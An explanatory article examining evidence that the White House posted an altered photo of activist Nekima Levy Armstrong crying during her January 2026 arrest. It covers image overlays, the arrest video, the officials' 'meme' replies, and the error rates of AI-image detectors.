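The Guardian found that the agent lined up exactly in the two images. His arm and a person behind him were in the same positions in both. The newspaper published the pair as a slider so readers could check the match.

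For Lead Stories, Thompson overlaid the two images in an animated GIF that alternates between them. She used InVID-WeVerify, a browser plugin that helps journalists check pictures and videos, and probably its CheckGIF tool. *InVID*, a guide to the plugin by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, says CheckGIF compares an original with an altered version, even a cropped one, and highlights the differences. The tool came from the fact-checking project EnVisu4, according to CEDMO, a Central European organisation that studies disinformation. *Manipulated photographs* (2023), an article about the origins of such a tool, describes this kind of GIF as "visual evidence". Readers can watch the face change while the room stays still, so they don't have to trust an expert.

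Thompson reported that the agent's body, the background and the blur were unchanged. Her animation is good evidence about positions and outlines but less useful for small changes of shade, because she worked from screenshots and a GIF can hold only 256 colours per frame.

In a fact check published in the San Mateo Daily Journal, the Associated Press noted that the badge around the agent's neck and the lights through the curtain, to the left of Levy Armstrong's head, were in the same positions in both images. It took this as a sign that the images were not simply photos taken at different times.

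The Washington Post reported that Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert and a co-founder of the digital forensics company GetReal Security, overlaid the images for the paper and determined that the White House had shared a manipulated one. The report, which the Daily Herald also ran, does not list what he checked, so it adds an expert's judgment but no further matching details.

Others seem to have compared the images side by side. CBS News published them that way and wrote that the White House image appeared the same except for the expression. Dupré also found the position of Levy Armstrong's body unchanged. A side-by-side comparison is weaker than an overlay because the viewer has to remember each detail while looking from one picture to the other, and could easily miss a shift of a few pixels.

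### Why it was not a second photo

The difference between the two faces could have had an innocent explanation. Photographers often take pictures in rapid bursts, and Levy Armstrong might have looked calm in one frame and broken down in a later one. The White House would then have picked a different photo from Noem's and only added the words.

The matches rule out two photos taken moments apart, because the people in the picture were moving. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 13 centimetres in a tenth of a second, a typical gap between frames in a burst. In that time the arms swing, the shoulders turn and a badge hanging from the neck shifts with the step. For two separate frames to match, the agent, his badge, his arm and the person behind him would all have had to return to exactly the same places in the frame.

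The camera would probably have moved as well. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. An analyst could then resize and slide the second photo to line up either the agent or the curtain, but not both.

Of the details the Associated Press listed, the badge is better evidence than the lights. The lights behind the curtain don't move, so a camera on a tripod would record them in the same place all day. They are useful mainly because their position beside Levy Armstrong's head depends on where she and the photographer were standing.

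A shorter gap between two photos would make the positions match better, but it would leave no time for her to start crying. Going from a closed mouth and dry cheeks to sobbing with tears running down her face takes at least a few seconds, and by then everyone walking in the picture would have taken several steps.

### The blur on the agent's face

The blur is the strongest match because somebody added it on a computer after the photographer took the picture. Two frames from a burst might conceivably show a badge in the same position, but neither would come out of the camera with a blurred face.

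Thompson describes the blur as pixelated. A program that pixelates a face divides the area into small squares and fills each one with the average colour of the pixels inside it. The result depends on where the squares begin. For example, a row of six pixels might have grey values of 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. If each square is two pixels wide and the first begins at 40, the averages are 50, 90 and 130. If the squares begin one pixel later, the first two averages are 70 and 110, so the same face produces a different pattern.

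Two people who pixelated the agent's face separately would therefore be unlikely to produce the same blur, even from the same photo. They would have to choose the same size of square and begin in the same place. It is much more likely that somebody blurred the face once and both published images came from that blurred copy. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, also describe the person escorting Levy Armstrong in the White House image as blurred, but it was Thompson who observed that the two blurs match.

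If the calm face is the original, the blur also indicates that the editor started with a copy in which somebody had already hidden the agent's face, not the raw camera file. That copy could have come from Noem's post or directly from her department, since the blur would look the same either way.

### Which came first, and which tool

An overlay alone does not show which image is the original. The absolute difference between two images is the same whichever one is subtracted from the other, so adding tears to a calm face would leave the same bright patch as removing them from a crying one. The blur does not help identify the original either, because it is in both images.

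Working out which version of a picture came first is a general problem in tracing the history of images. *Beyond Pixels* (2018) gives the example of someone who crops a photo, strengthens its colours and then weakens them again. Comparing the pixels of the resulting copies may not show which came from which. The lettering on the White House image is a small hint that it came later, because adding words is easier than removing them and rebuilding what was behind them. But someone could also add lettering to a genuine photo of a crying woman, so the words don't show which face came first.

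Compression can sometimes show which of two images was edited from the other. JPEG, the most common photo format, loses a little detail each time a program saves the picture. An edited JPEG therefore has traces of two rounds of compression, while its source has traces of only the first, and *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) relies on this difference. The method would be hard to use on the arrest images because X compresses pictures again after users upload them, so the order of the posts is a more practical clue.

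An overlay also cannot reveal an edit that both images share. If somebody had erased an object from the office before Noem posted her photo, it would be missing from both pictures and the subtraction would show nothing there. The blur is an edit of this kind, and people know about it only because it is obvious.

The matching background doesn't identify the tool either. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) explains that some AI systems paste the new area back onto the original picture, which leaves the rest unchanged.

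Even when an AI model alters the background, the changes may be hard to see. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) examined 1,653 AI-edited pictures that software had lined up with their originals. Only about 3 percent of the pixels outside the edited area had visibly changed colour.

Other tests found more unintended change. Li and Chu had five AI models replace text in about 200 pictures. Google's Nano Banana changed an average of 11.46 percent of the pixels outside the target area, compared with 3.49 percent for the model that changed the fewest. When asked to rename a noodle shop on its sign, the model also changed the name on a distant menu. These edits were to text, so the figures may not apply to faces.

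In *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and two other models to turn a red bus into a yellow taxi. Differences appeared well outside the bus, including in the shadows, reflections and viewpoint. Similar shifts in the agent or the curtain in the White House image would have been a reason to suspect AI. Neither visibly shifted, so the background is consistent with either an AI edit or manual retouching.

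## How the Noem image was shown to be the original

News outlets, including Fortune (2026), call the Noem image the original, but the overlay alone cannot show that. Levy Armstrong might really have been sobbing, and somebody at Homeland Security might have edited her face to look calm before Noem posted the picture. Both images could also be edits of a third photo that nobody outside the government has seen, perhaps one in which she was frowning or speaking.

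Motive is weak evidence of which photo is the original, even if it sounds far-fetched that officials would make a woman they were prosecuting look more dignified. *Minnesota Civil Rights Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Arrested* (Gee NY, 2026) reports that a senior White House official told NBC News that the crying version was the modified one. Other evidence supports this without relying on an official's word, and the strongest is a video of the arrest.

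### Which version appeared first

The Intercept looked for both versions with several image search tools. The one showing Armstrong calm first appeared online in two posts by Noem, and the one showing her crying apparently first appeared on the White House account about half an hour later.

A reverse image search starts from a picture instead of words. The search company's software visits public web pages, copies the pictures it finds and reduces each one to a short numerical fingerprint. One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down, then writes 1 for each pixel that is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and 0 for each that isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of these digits, while a resized copy of the same photo might differ in two or three. Commercial search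 engines use more elaborate fingerprints, but they also look for stored pictures whose fingerprints are close to the uploaded picture's.

This tolerance lets the search find copies that X has compressed. But a search for the calm picture may also return the crying one, because most of the scene is the same. If the new face and the lettering changed 9 of the 64 digits, a search engine that accepts up to 10 differences would match the two versions, and a person would have to sort the results by expression before checking which came first.

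The dates in the results can also mislead, because some search tools list the day their software found a copy, which may be later than the day somebody posted it. They also miss pictures in emails and private messages, and posts deleted before the software found them.

Anyone with the web addresses of the two X posts can confirm their order without trusting a search engine, because each address contains a long identification number that encodes the time of posting. Dividing that number by 4,194,304, dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. A post made 33 minutes after another therefore has a number about 8.3 trillion higher.

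The order of the posts is therefore not in serious doubt, but it doesn't settle which image is the original, because people can publish an edited picture first. Order is more informative when the two publishers are strangers, because the second may have had only the first one's post to work from. That reasoning is weak here, because White House staff may have had the file before Noem posted it.

The Intercept did not report finding any photo of Levy Armstrong crying that was older than the White House's post. The search tools might have found one if a genuine photo had been circulating that morning, so its absence is more useful than the results they did return.

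Homeland Security also used the calm version in its press release about the arrest, according to the news article *White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*, so the department treated that picture as its official one. This adds little independent evidence, though, because Noem ran the department, and the release and her posts probably used the same file.

### What her husband filmed

Levy Armstrong's husband, Marques Armstrong, filmed the arrest on 22 January, and she released the video the next day. It runs for more than seven minutes. Brook and Raza report for the Associated Press that it begins with several federal agents approaching to arrest her and also shows them handcuffing her and leading her into a government vehicle.

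Levy Armstrong asks the agents to treat her with dignity and respect. One says they have to handcuff her, while another holds up a phone and appears to record. She asks why he is recording and asks him not to. "It's not going to be on Twitter," he replies. "It's not going to be on anything like that." He also tells her, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

CNN broadcast part of this exchange when it interviewed her after her release. In GoTranscript's automated transcript of the segment, *Armstrong disputes affidavit, calls church protest peaceful (Full Transcript)*, she explains her objection: "I don't want to be a trophy for MAGA."

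Brook and Raza found that Levy Armstrong did not appear to cry at any point in the video. She talked with the agents and told them the arrest was "a significant abuse of power". The agent who was filming answered that he wasn't there for a political debate. The conversation is also evidence that she wasn't sobbing, because someone crying as hard as the woman in the White House image would have trouble arguing about ICE in full sentences.

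The Minnesota Star Tribune also found her composed in the footage, and a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist, drawing on both photos and video, described a "mostly impassive expression". Her expression may have changed at times during the arrest, but a breakdown would hardly fit that description.

The video came from people with an obvious interest in the dispute. Marques Armstrong could have cut out an awkward moment, and Brook and Raza do not say whether the recording is one unbroken take. But faking Levy Armstrong's calm would have been much harder than altering a still photo, because her face, her voice and the agents' replies had to match for seven minutes. The government was also well placed to expose a fake, because its own agent had apparently recorded the same event. Homeland Security did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, and no official appears to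 have disputed the video since.

### Whether the video covers the moment of the photo

Levy Armstrong is walking with her arms behind her back in the Noem image, so it was probably taken after she was handcuffed and before the agents put her in the vehicle. Her husband's video shows both events, but no news outlet appears to have found the exact moment of the photo in it.

Captions and news reports disagree about whether the arrest happened in Minneapolis or St. Paul, but it was almost certainly Minneapolis. In a longer transcript of her CNN interview, GoTranscript's *Activist recounts surveillance, arrest, and church protest dispute (Full Transcript)*, Levy Armstrong says she had been staying at a hotel in downtown Minneapolis, about eight minutes from the federal courthouse, so that she could turn herself in if a warrant appeared. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Federal Officials Broke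 Surrender Agreement in Arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong* (2026) also reports that agents arrested her at the hotel where she was staying. The references to St. Paul probably come from the protest, which was at Cities Church in that city.

The setting of the Noem image looks more like an office than a hotel, though it might be a lobby or meeting area in the hotel. No published report identifies the room. If somebody took the picture at a government building after the drive, the husband's video would show only that Levy Armstrong was calm when she got into the vehicle, because it had ended by the time of the photo.

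Her lawyer's description suggests that Noem's picture was taken at the hotel. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes a court filing from the start of February, in which Jordan Kushner wrote that the picture showed his client "being arrested and escorted in handcuffs". Kushner was at the arrest, so he had probably seen the room.

If the picture comes from the hotel, a short gap in the video would not matter much. Marques Armstrong may have lost sight of his wife's face for a few seconds while agents walked her out, but heavy crying leaves wet cheeks, red eyes and an unsteady voice for minutes. He would have had to miss these signs as well as the crying itself.

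A viewer could look for the moment of the photo in the video by finding the curtain and lights that appear beside Levy Armstrong's head in both images. Her pink lipstick, which is missing from the White House image, would be easier to check. Her expression could have changed in a moment, but her lipstick would not have disappeared and come back while agents led her to a car in handcuffs. If the video shows pink lips throughout the arrest, it supports the Noem image even if it doesn't include the exact moment of the photo. None of the news reports on the video mentions her lipstick.

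### The people who were there

On the day of the arrest, Kushner said that Levy Armstrong had been "completely calm and composed and rational" and that "There was no one crying", according to the fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal. He also said that any pictures or video from the administration showing her in tears were manipulated.

Kushner was Levy Armstrong's lawyer and had reason to defend her, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But he also said that her husband had filmed the arrest, that the video "dismantles what they claim" and that it would be out soon. He would have been foolish to tell reporters to wait for the video if he knew it showed her breaking down. It came out the next day and matched his description.

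He repeated the claim to the court in February, in a request to loosen the conditions of her release. The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* reports that he called Noem's picture the original and cited the White House's altered one as a sign of the government's bad faith. The filing adds no new proof about the image, but it is a little more credible than a remark to a reporter because a lawyer who knowingly misleads a judge risks professional discipline.

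Levy Armstrong's account agrees with his. In an audio message recorded during a call from jail, she said the video exposed the administration's use of AI to manipulate images of her arrest. She could know that she had not cried, but not which tool someone had used to alter the photo. She told CNN she learned about the altered picture from her husband while she was in custody. She answered "Absolutely" when the interviewer said she had known the image was a lie.

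The Spokesman-Recorder reports that another attorney was at the scene, and that Homeland Security agents later stopped her because they believed she had taken a phone. She does not seem to have said publicly whether Levy Armstrong cried, and neither do the agents, some of whom were close enough to see Levy Armstrong's face throughout.

### The agent's phone

The agent with the phone may have recorded the scene in both images. Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House* argues that the images appear to be screen grabs from footage of the arrest, likely filmed by an agent taking part. It bases this on the camera angle and other recordings of the event, and cites no government statement or frame from the footage itself.

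The inference is a good one. The photographer was evidently close to Levy Armstrong, inside a building, during a federal arrest, and her husband's video shows an agent holding up a phone at the time. Noem's department had a picture to publish the same morning. Levy Armstrong also told CNN that the agent had said somebody asked him to record. If so, the footage was probably meant for someone else, and he may not have known where it would end up when he promised it wouldn't be on Twitter.

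However, in the longer GoTranscript page, Levy Armstrong asks whether recording is departmental policy and, if it isn't, whether the agent can stop. The next words are "Yes. Thank you." If the agent said yes and put the phone away before she started walking, the images must come from something he recorded later or from another agent's camera. But the transcript attributes several voices to one speaker, so it is unclear who said yes, or to what.

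The agent's employer is also uncertain. Levy Armstrong called him an FBI agent, but Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that both Homeland Security and FBI agents had made the arrest, according to MPR News' *Attorney general* (2026). Brook and Raza do not say which agency he worked for. If he was with the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, the footage had to reach Noem's department before she could post a frame from it. In that case, several people could have had a copy before the public saw anything.

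If the images came from a video, there would be many more pictures of the same few seconds. Phones commonly record 30 frames a second, and a person walking at an ordinary pace moves only about 4 centimetres between frames. Two neighbouring frames could therefore line up much more closely than two photos from a burst, but she would have even less time to start crying between them.

### Whether the original file is public

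As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have released the agent's footage or the original photo file. The published evidence consists of Noem's compressed copy on X, the same picture in the press release, and the husband's video from a different camera.

The footage has come up in the criminal case, but only as an allegation. On 6 August lawyers for Georgia Fort, one of the two journalists among the defendants, asked the court to dismiss her charges as vindictive. In a footnote, *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (Walker, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) asserts that the government "staged and filmed arrests of certain defendants" and then spread the footage, having first altered Levy Armstrong's. The footnote cites no exhibit for this and doesn't mention that Noem had published an unaltered version. It shows that the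 defence believes a government recording exists, but not that anyone has submitted it to the court.

The accounts of Kushner's February filing describe the two posts but don't mention the footage or an original file. MPR News's coverage of the November hearings doesn't mention them either. Defence lawyers might already have the recording, because federal prosecutors have to share some of their evidence before trial. This evidence often stays out of public view unless one side files it or shows it in court.

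With the agent's footage, an analyst could find the frame that matches the position of the badge, the agent's arm and the person behind him, then check the frames before and after it. If Levy Armstrong had been sobbing, dozens of neighbouring frames would show tears and an open mouth. If the Noem image is the original, those frames would show the same calm face, and the agent's face would presumably not be blurred yet. The file might also record when the agent made it and on what device, information that websites usually remove from uploaded pictures.

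## What the White House said when asked

Reporters began asking the White House about the picture within hours after it was posted. Most got no direct answer, only a link to an X post by Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director.

Dorr had reshared the White House image with a comment that began "YET AGAIN" and was addressed "to the people who feel the need to reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". He wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He ended with "Thank you for your attention to this matter", a sign-off that Trump often uses. Thompson recorded the post's web address for Lead Stories, and the identification number in it shows that Dorr posted at 1:51 p.m. Eastern, just under three hours after the altered picture went up.

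The press office answered several different questions with this one post. CBS News had asked whether the photo was altered. Thompson had asked whether the White House altered it and, if so, why. Marcus, in The Independent's *White House appears to admit it altered image of Minnesota protester’s arrest*, had asked whether the White House used AI or other editing software. The press office also referred The Minnesota Star Tribune and The Intercept to Dorr.

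Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, made fun of the question. According to the Daily Herald, she wrote on X, "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD?!?!?!?!?!" People online use alternating capitals to repeat someone's words in a silly voice.

NOTUS got a fuller answer, though it was mostly about pictures of ICE detainees that Trump had shown reporters earlier that week. An unnamed spokesperson said by email that the White House account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message", and that the detainees in Trump's pictures "were not digitally altered". The spokesperson then told NOTUS to cover the crimes of immigrants and of the church protesters instead.

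### From "did not deny" to "confirmed"

Journalists differed on whether these replies amounted to an admission. Thompson wrote only that the White House "did not deny the alterations". AFP wrote that Dorr had "tacitly acknowledged" them, and Marcus wrote that the administration "appeared to admit" them. NOTUS used "admits" in its headline. Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, wrote on X that the White House had "confirmed" posting a fake image.

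Dale does not seem to have received a better answer from the White House than anyone else. Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* quotes his post, which mentions no White House response except the link to Dorr. TheWrap still cited Dale in reporting a confirmation, even though the White House had sent TheWrap's own reporters the same link, and LBC's *White House posts digitally altered picture of woman arrested after ICE protest* reproduced his post. The many articles that say "confirmed" therefore do not each report a separate confirmation.

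At least one headline probably misleads readers about the reply. IBTimes UK's *White House Confirms Altered Arrest Image 'For Giggles,' Dismisses Backlash* puts "for giggles" in quotation marks, but neither Dorr nor Jackson used those words in their posts.

### What the replies are evidence of

Taken literally, Dorr's post is not an admission that anyone changed Levy Armstrong's face. People also use "meme" for a genuine photo with a joke or slogan written across it, and the White House had added lettering to this image.

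That reading is hard to believe in context. Dorr was responding to people who said the tears were fake, and he accused them of defending criminals without saying they were wrong. If the tears had been real, he could have said so, and the government could have released more of the footage to embarrass its critics. The email to NOTUS is also evidence against that reading. The White House denied editing the detainee pictures, so its failure to deny editing this one looks deliberate.

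Dorr had used the line before. In March 2025 the White House posted an AI-generated cartoon of a woman crying as an immigration officer handcuffed her. Dorr answered complaints with "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue", according to The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls*. That cartoon was openly artificial, so by reusing the line ten months later he put the Levy Armstrong picture in the same category, which is close to admitting that it was made up. The reuse also suggests that he gave a stock reply with little thought to the exact question.

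Jackson's post is weaker evidence. People mock questions whose answer is obviously yes, but they also mock accusations they consider ridiculous.

AFP's "tacitly acknowledged" is probably the fairest description of Dorr's reply. An unnamed senior White House official reportedly did answer the question, telling NBC News that the crying version was the modified one, so "confirmed" fits that statement better. The case for alteration would be nearly as strong without any White House statement, because the overlays and the arrest video don't depend on it.

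As of early December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly who edited the image, what tool they used, or why. Officials also don't appear to have said who approved the post, or whether that person knew the tears were fake. Dorr could probably have found out, since the Daily Herald reports that he coordinated the White House's digital strategy.

Some writers offered their own explanations. PetaPixel reasoned that, with no explanation from officials, "it can only be assumed" that somebody used an AI application. But officials could just as easily refuse to discuss an edit made in Photoshop. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that officials "wanted to make her look bad". The picture and the words on it make that motive very plausible, but it is still an inference because officials have not explained the edit.

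### The case for calling it a meme

The White House had a record of posting pictures of its targets in tears. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that strongly criticized the image, called this "a house style of sorts".

The cartoon from March 2025 showed Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, whom the White House described as a previously deported felon convicted of fentanyl trafficking. ICE had arrested her in Philadelphia two weeks earlier. That week X users were using a new image tool in ChatGPT to turn their photos into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and the White House joined in. Know Your Meme's *The White House's Studio Ghibli AI Deportation Tweet* (2025) records more than 51 million views in a day. Many people found the post cruel, but they could hardly mistake it for a photograph. Alex Pfeiffer, another communications official, defended it by saying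 that it was "a drawing" and that the administration would keep deporting fentanyl dealers, "even the ones that cry".

In July 2025 the White House used AI to add tears to the official portrait of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California who had criticised an immigration raid on a cannabis farm, and called him "Cryin' Jimmy". According to TheWrap's *White House Mocks Congressman With AI-Altered Photo on Social Media*, the post also included an invented quotation about strawberry pickers, written in the same alternating capitals that Jackson later used.

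Someone who followed the account closely could have seen the image of Levy Armstrong crying as the third picture in a series. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, made roughly this argument in the Associated Press story *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026). He said that people who are "terminally online" would "instantly recognize it as a meme", and he thought a fierce reaction was useful because it helps a post spread. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that edited images like this are common in partisan politics and could count as a modern form of political cartoon, although he found them undignified coming from a government account.

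The White House kept joking about arrests in the same case. After agents arrested Don Lemon, it posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons." Readers could understand the pun without knowing how the picture was made.

### Why critics rejected the label

The joke in the Levy Armstrong picture, if there was one, only works for people who know that she didn't cry. Everyone else sees a woman sobbing during an arrest that really happened that morning. Henry partly conceded this, saying that grandparents might not understand the meme but would ask their children or grandchildren about it "because it looks real." Some surely would, but others would have no reason to ask.

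Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert who overlaid the two images, distinguished deceptive images from tasteless ones. He told The Washington Post, the Daily Herald's source, that the video of Trump as a fighter pilot was "tasteless and disturbing" but "not designed to be deceptive", whereas the arrest picture was "clearly manipulated, clearly not labeled". Farid can't know what the editor intended, but both of those facts are visible in the post, and a picture can mislead people regardless of its maker's intent.

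Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, saw "a new level of manipulative propaganda" in the choice of a slight edit over a blatant fake. This may have been less new than he suggested, since Trump had posted a fairly realistic fake video of the FBI arresting Barack Obama the previous summer. But viewers could quickly discover that Obama had not been arrested, because the arrest of a former president would have been the biggest news story in the world. Levy Armstrong really was arrested, so checking the news would only have made the altered picture more believable.

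The Gomez portrait is the harder precedent for the critics to distinguish, because it too began as a real photograph and had no label. Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at The Washington Post, complained at the time that there was "No disclosure it's fake". But politicians don't cry in their official portraits, and readers could tell from the mocking caption how to take it. The White House gave the Levy Armstrong picture a serious caption about attacks on places of worship, and TheWrap quotes Attorney General Pam Bondi using the same sentence in her statement about the arrest. A reader would reasonably take a picture with that caption as part of the announcement.

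David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme "certainly seems like an attempt to cast it as a joke", presumably to protect the White House from criticism for publishing manipulated media. He found the purpose of the arrest picture "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. Rand did not claim to know the motive, but his reading is consistent with the timing, since Dorr called the picture a meme only after people had complained.

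Trump himself had treated a supposedly faked photo as a serious offence rather than a meme. During the 2024 campaign, he wrongly accused Kamala Harris of using AI to invent a crowd at one of her rallies.

Farid also raised the question of trust, asking why anyone should believe the White House's images of Venezuelan drug boats if it posts fake pictures. The White House uses the same account for jokes and official news. The email to NOTUS shows that this problem had already begun on the day of the arrest, when a spokesperson had to explain which of the White House's pictures were real.

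### The note that X users attached

Readers added the correction to the post through a Community Note, which X displays under the heading "readers added context." The note began "Digitally altered image" and also mentioned the missing disclosure. TheWrap reported that the post "has since been updated" with added context, which could sound as if the White House had amended it.

X asks the volunteers who write these notes to link to a source, but neither TheWrap nor PetaPixel identifies the one used here. The Lead Stories fact check would have been an obvious choice. It included the animated comparison and the times of both posts, and Thompson had added Dorr's reply by 3:32 p.m. Eastern on the day of the arrest. A note based on a fact check brings its findings to more people but doesn't independently confirm them.

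People looking at the post could learn from the note that the picture was altered, which they could not learn from the White House's replies. Dorr commented on his own account, and even a reader who found his comment would have learned only that there would be more memes.

The White House does not appear to have added its own label to the picture or taken it down. The post was evidently still up in early February, when it passed 6 million views, and no news outlet seems to have reported its removal since.

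## What AI-image detectors and re-creations showed

The White House has not said how it made the picture of Levy Armstrong crying, so most clues to the method come from outside tests. The New York Times ran two on the day of the arrest. It put both images through a deepfake detector from the company Resemble AI, which classed the Noem image as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the White House image. The newspaper also used Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter the Noem image, and both produced pictures nearly identical to the White House's version.

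The detector's result is further evidence that the White House image was the edited one. The re-creations show how easily someone could have made it. Neither shows which tool the editor used.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

Several technology companies now offer free checkers, but most recognise only material from the company's own AI tools (EBU Spotlight, 2026). A general detector such as Resemble AI's is meant to work on pictures made with any tool.

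To build an AI-image detector, developers collect many images they know are real and many they know came from AI. They run the images through a neural network, which gives each one a score, usually between 0 and 1. After each batch, the training program adjusts the network slightly so that AI images score higher and real ones lower. The developers don't specify which features to look for, so the network may end up responding to overly smooth skin, or to faint regular patterns in the pixels that people can't see.

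Someone then has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as AI. An image that scores 0.62 counts as AI if the threshold is 0.5 and as real if it is 0.7. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes, so a detector's success rate on fakes means little without its error rate on real photos. In tests for *Seeing the Edit*, a detector called PIM flagged 94 percent of AI-edited pictures but also 89 percent of untouched photos.

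Many detectors can also produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that raised the score most. One way to make a heatmap is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Deepfake Detection Heatmap*, Resemble AI's chief executive, Ahmed (2026), warns that "High activation on the forehead does not confirm that the forehead was manipulated", because compression or odd lighting can also cause high activation.

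He adds that heatmaps often highlight the eyes, mouth and jaw, where face fakes tend to contain errors. A detector that has learned to focus on faces might also highlight the face in a false alarm, so the location flagged in the White House image is less informative than it seems.

### What Resemble AI discloses

The New York Times did not name the version it used. It was probably DETECT-3B Omni, which the company had announced by 8 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

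Resemble AI says on its product page for *DETECT-3B Omni* that it trained the system's image and video parts on millions of images and hundreds of thousands of video clips. It reports more than 99 percent accuracy on images from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 98 percent on Midjourney v7 and 94 percent on Stable Diffusion. The list does not include Grok, and Google had released newer image models than Gemini 2.0 Flash before the arrest.

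Those figures appear to be for images made entirely by AI. For real photos in which AI has changed only one region, the company says accuracy "exceeds 85%". This is the most relevant number for the White House image, but the company doesn't say on the page which edits it tested, or how often the detector wrongly flagged real photos in the same test.

The company also reports an "equal error rate" of about 9 percent for images, calculated across several test sets. This means that, at the threshold where the rates of false alarms and misses are equal, the detector would wrongly flag about 9 of every 100 real photos and miss about 9 of every 100 AI images.

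Resemble AI has since replaced this model with DETECT-World. The company's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking* reports that the newer model missed 4.3 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 4 percent of real pictures in a test on 1,000 images. Nobody appears to have published its results for the two arrest images.

### How often detectors are wrong

Independent tests have found much higher error rates than companies usually advertise, although none of the three below included Resemble AI's detector.

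NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five commercial AI-image detectors in late April and early May 2026. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes the test, which used 15 real images related to the war between the United States and Iran. NewsGuard had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok edit each image twice. For the light edit, it asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed what the picture seemed to show, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship.

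That made 45 images in three groups of 15. The table shows how many in each group the tools rated as AI, meaning a score of 50 percent or more.

| Tool | Real images | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because NewsGuard gives it as both nine images and 73.33 percent, which would be 11.

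The tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. NewsGuard also reports that they labeled between 27 and 93 percent of "the same set of images" as AI, but that range covers only the 15 lightly edited ones. These percentages are not error rates, because there is no agreed right answer for images that show real events but were altered with AI. ScamAI's co-founder told Blachez and colleagues that his company counts any AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag only fully generated or heavily edited images.

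The White House image is closer to the heavily edited group, since the edit changed what the photo seemed to show. Each tool detected between 5 and 15 of the 15 fakes in that group. Hive and Sightengine never flagged a real photo as fake, but they missed more of the heavy edits than the other tools did. AI or Not did well on both counts. I would not conclude much about which tool is best from so few pictures, since a single image changes a tool's result by almost 7 percentage points.

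A larger test produced worse results. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and general AI models on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs. The ten conventional detectors among them, which give each image a score, caught an average of 28 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged an average of 12 percent of the real photographs. One of these detectors averaged 95 percent accuracy on eight older collections of test images but 61 percent on this one.

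The same study included 20 edited pictures and their originals, so it closely parallels the newspaper's test. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the systems classified both versions as real. One pair came from a case in which somebody submitted an edited photo as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. The editor had removed two parked vehicles, and none of the 24 systems correctly told the versions apart. Resemble AI's detector classified the two arrest images differently, and all the other evidence supports its classifications. Most of the systems in the study would probably not have told the two images apart correctly.

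General AI models such as Gemini did better than the conventional detectors, partly because they used clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 posts to leave only the disputed image, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62 to 34 percent. The researchers also note that a model may have encountered a famous fake before. A chatbot asked about the crying picture today could answer correctly because it learned from news coverage, even if it can't detect any sign of editing in the image itself.

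### Why edited photos are hard to detect

Older forensic software looks for local traces, such as a seam around a pasted object, and may find none if an AI editor has redrawn the whole picture. *Seeing the Edit* tested ready-made detectors on photos edited with Google's Nano Banana. No detector scored above 58 on a measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a separate set, which included changes of facial expression, the best score was 57.

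Training detectors on examples from the same editor raised their scores, in the case of one called TruFor from 47 to 99. However, TruFor had mostly learned to recognise Nano Banana's output, not the edits. When researchers put the original content back over the changed area of edited photos, TruFor could still tell them from the untouched originals, with a score of 82. It scored only 72 when they placed just the edited patch on the original photo. On photos edited by a different AI model, Qwen, it scored 41, slightly worse than guessing.

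A detector's success can therefore depend heavily on which AI tools' images its developers trained it on. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the journalism magazine CJR that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types". Nobody outside the government knows which tool made the White House image, so nobody can say whether Resemble AI had trained its detector on that tool's output.

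### Why the overlay makes the verdict more useful

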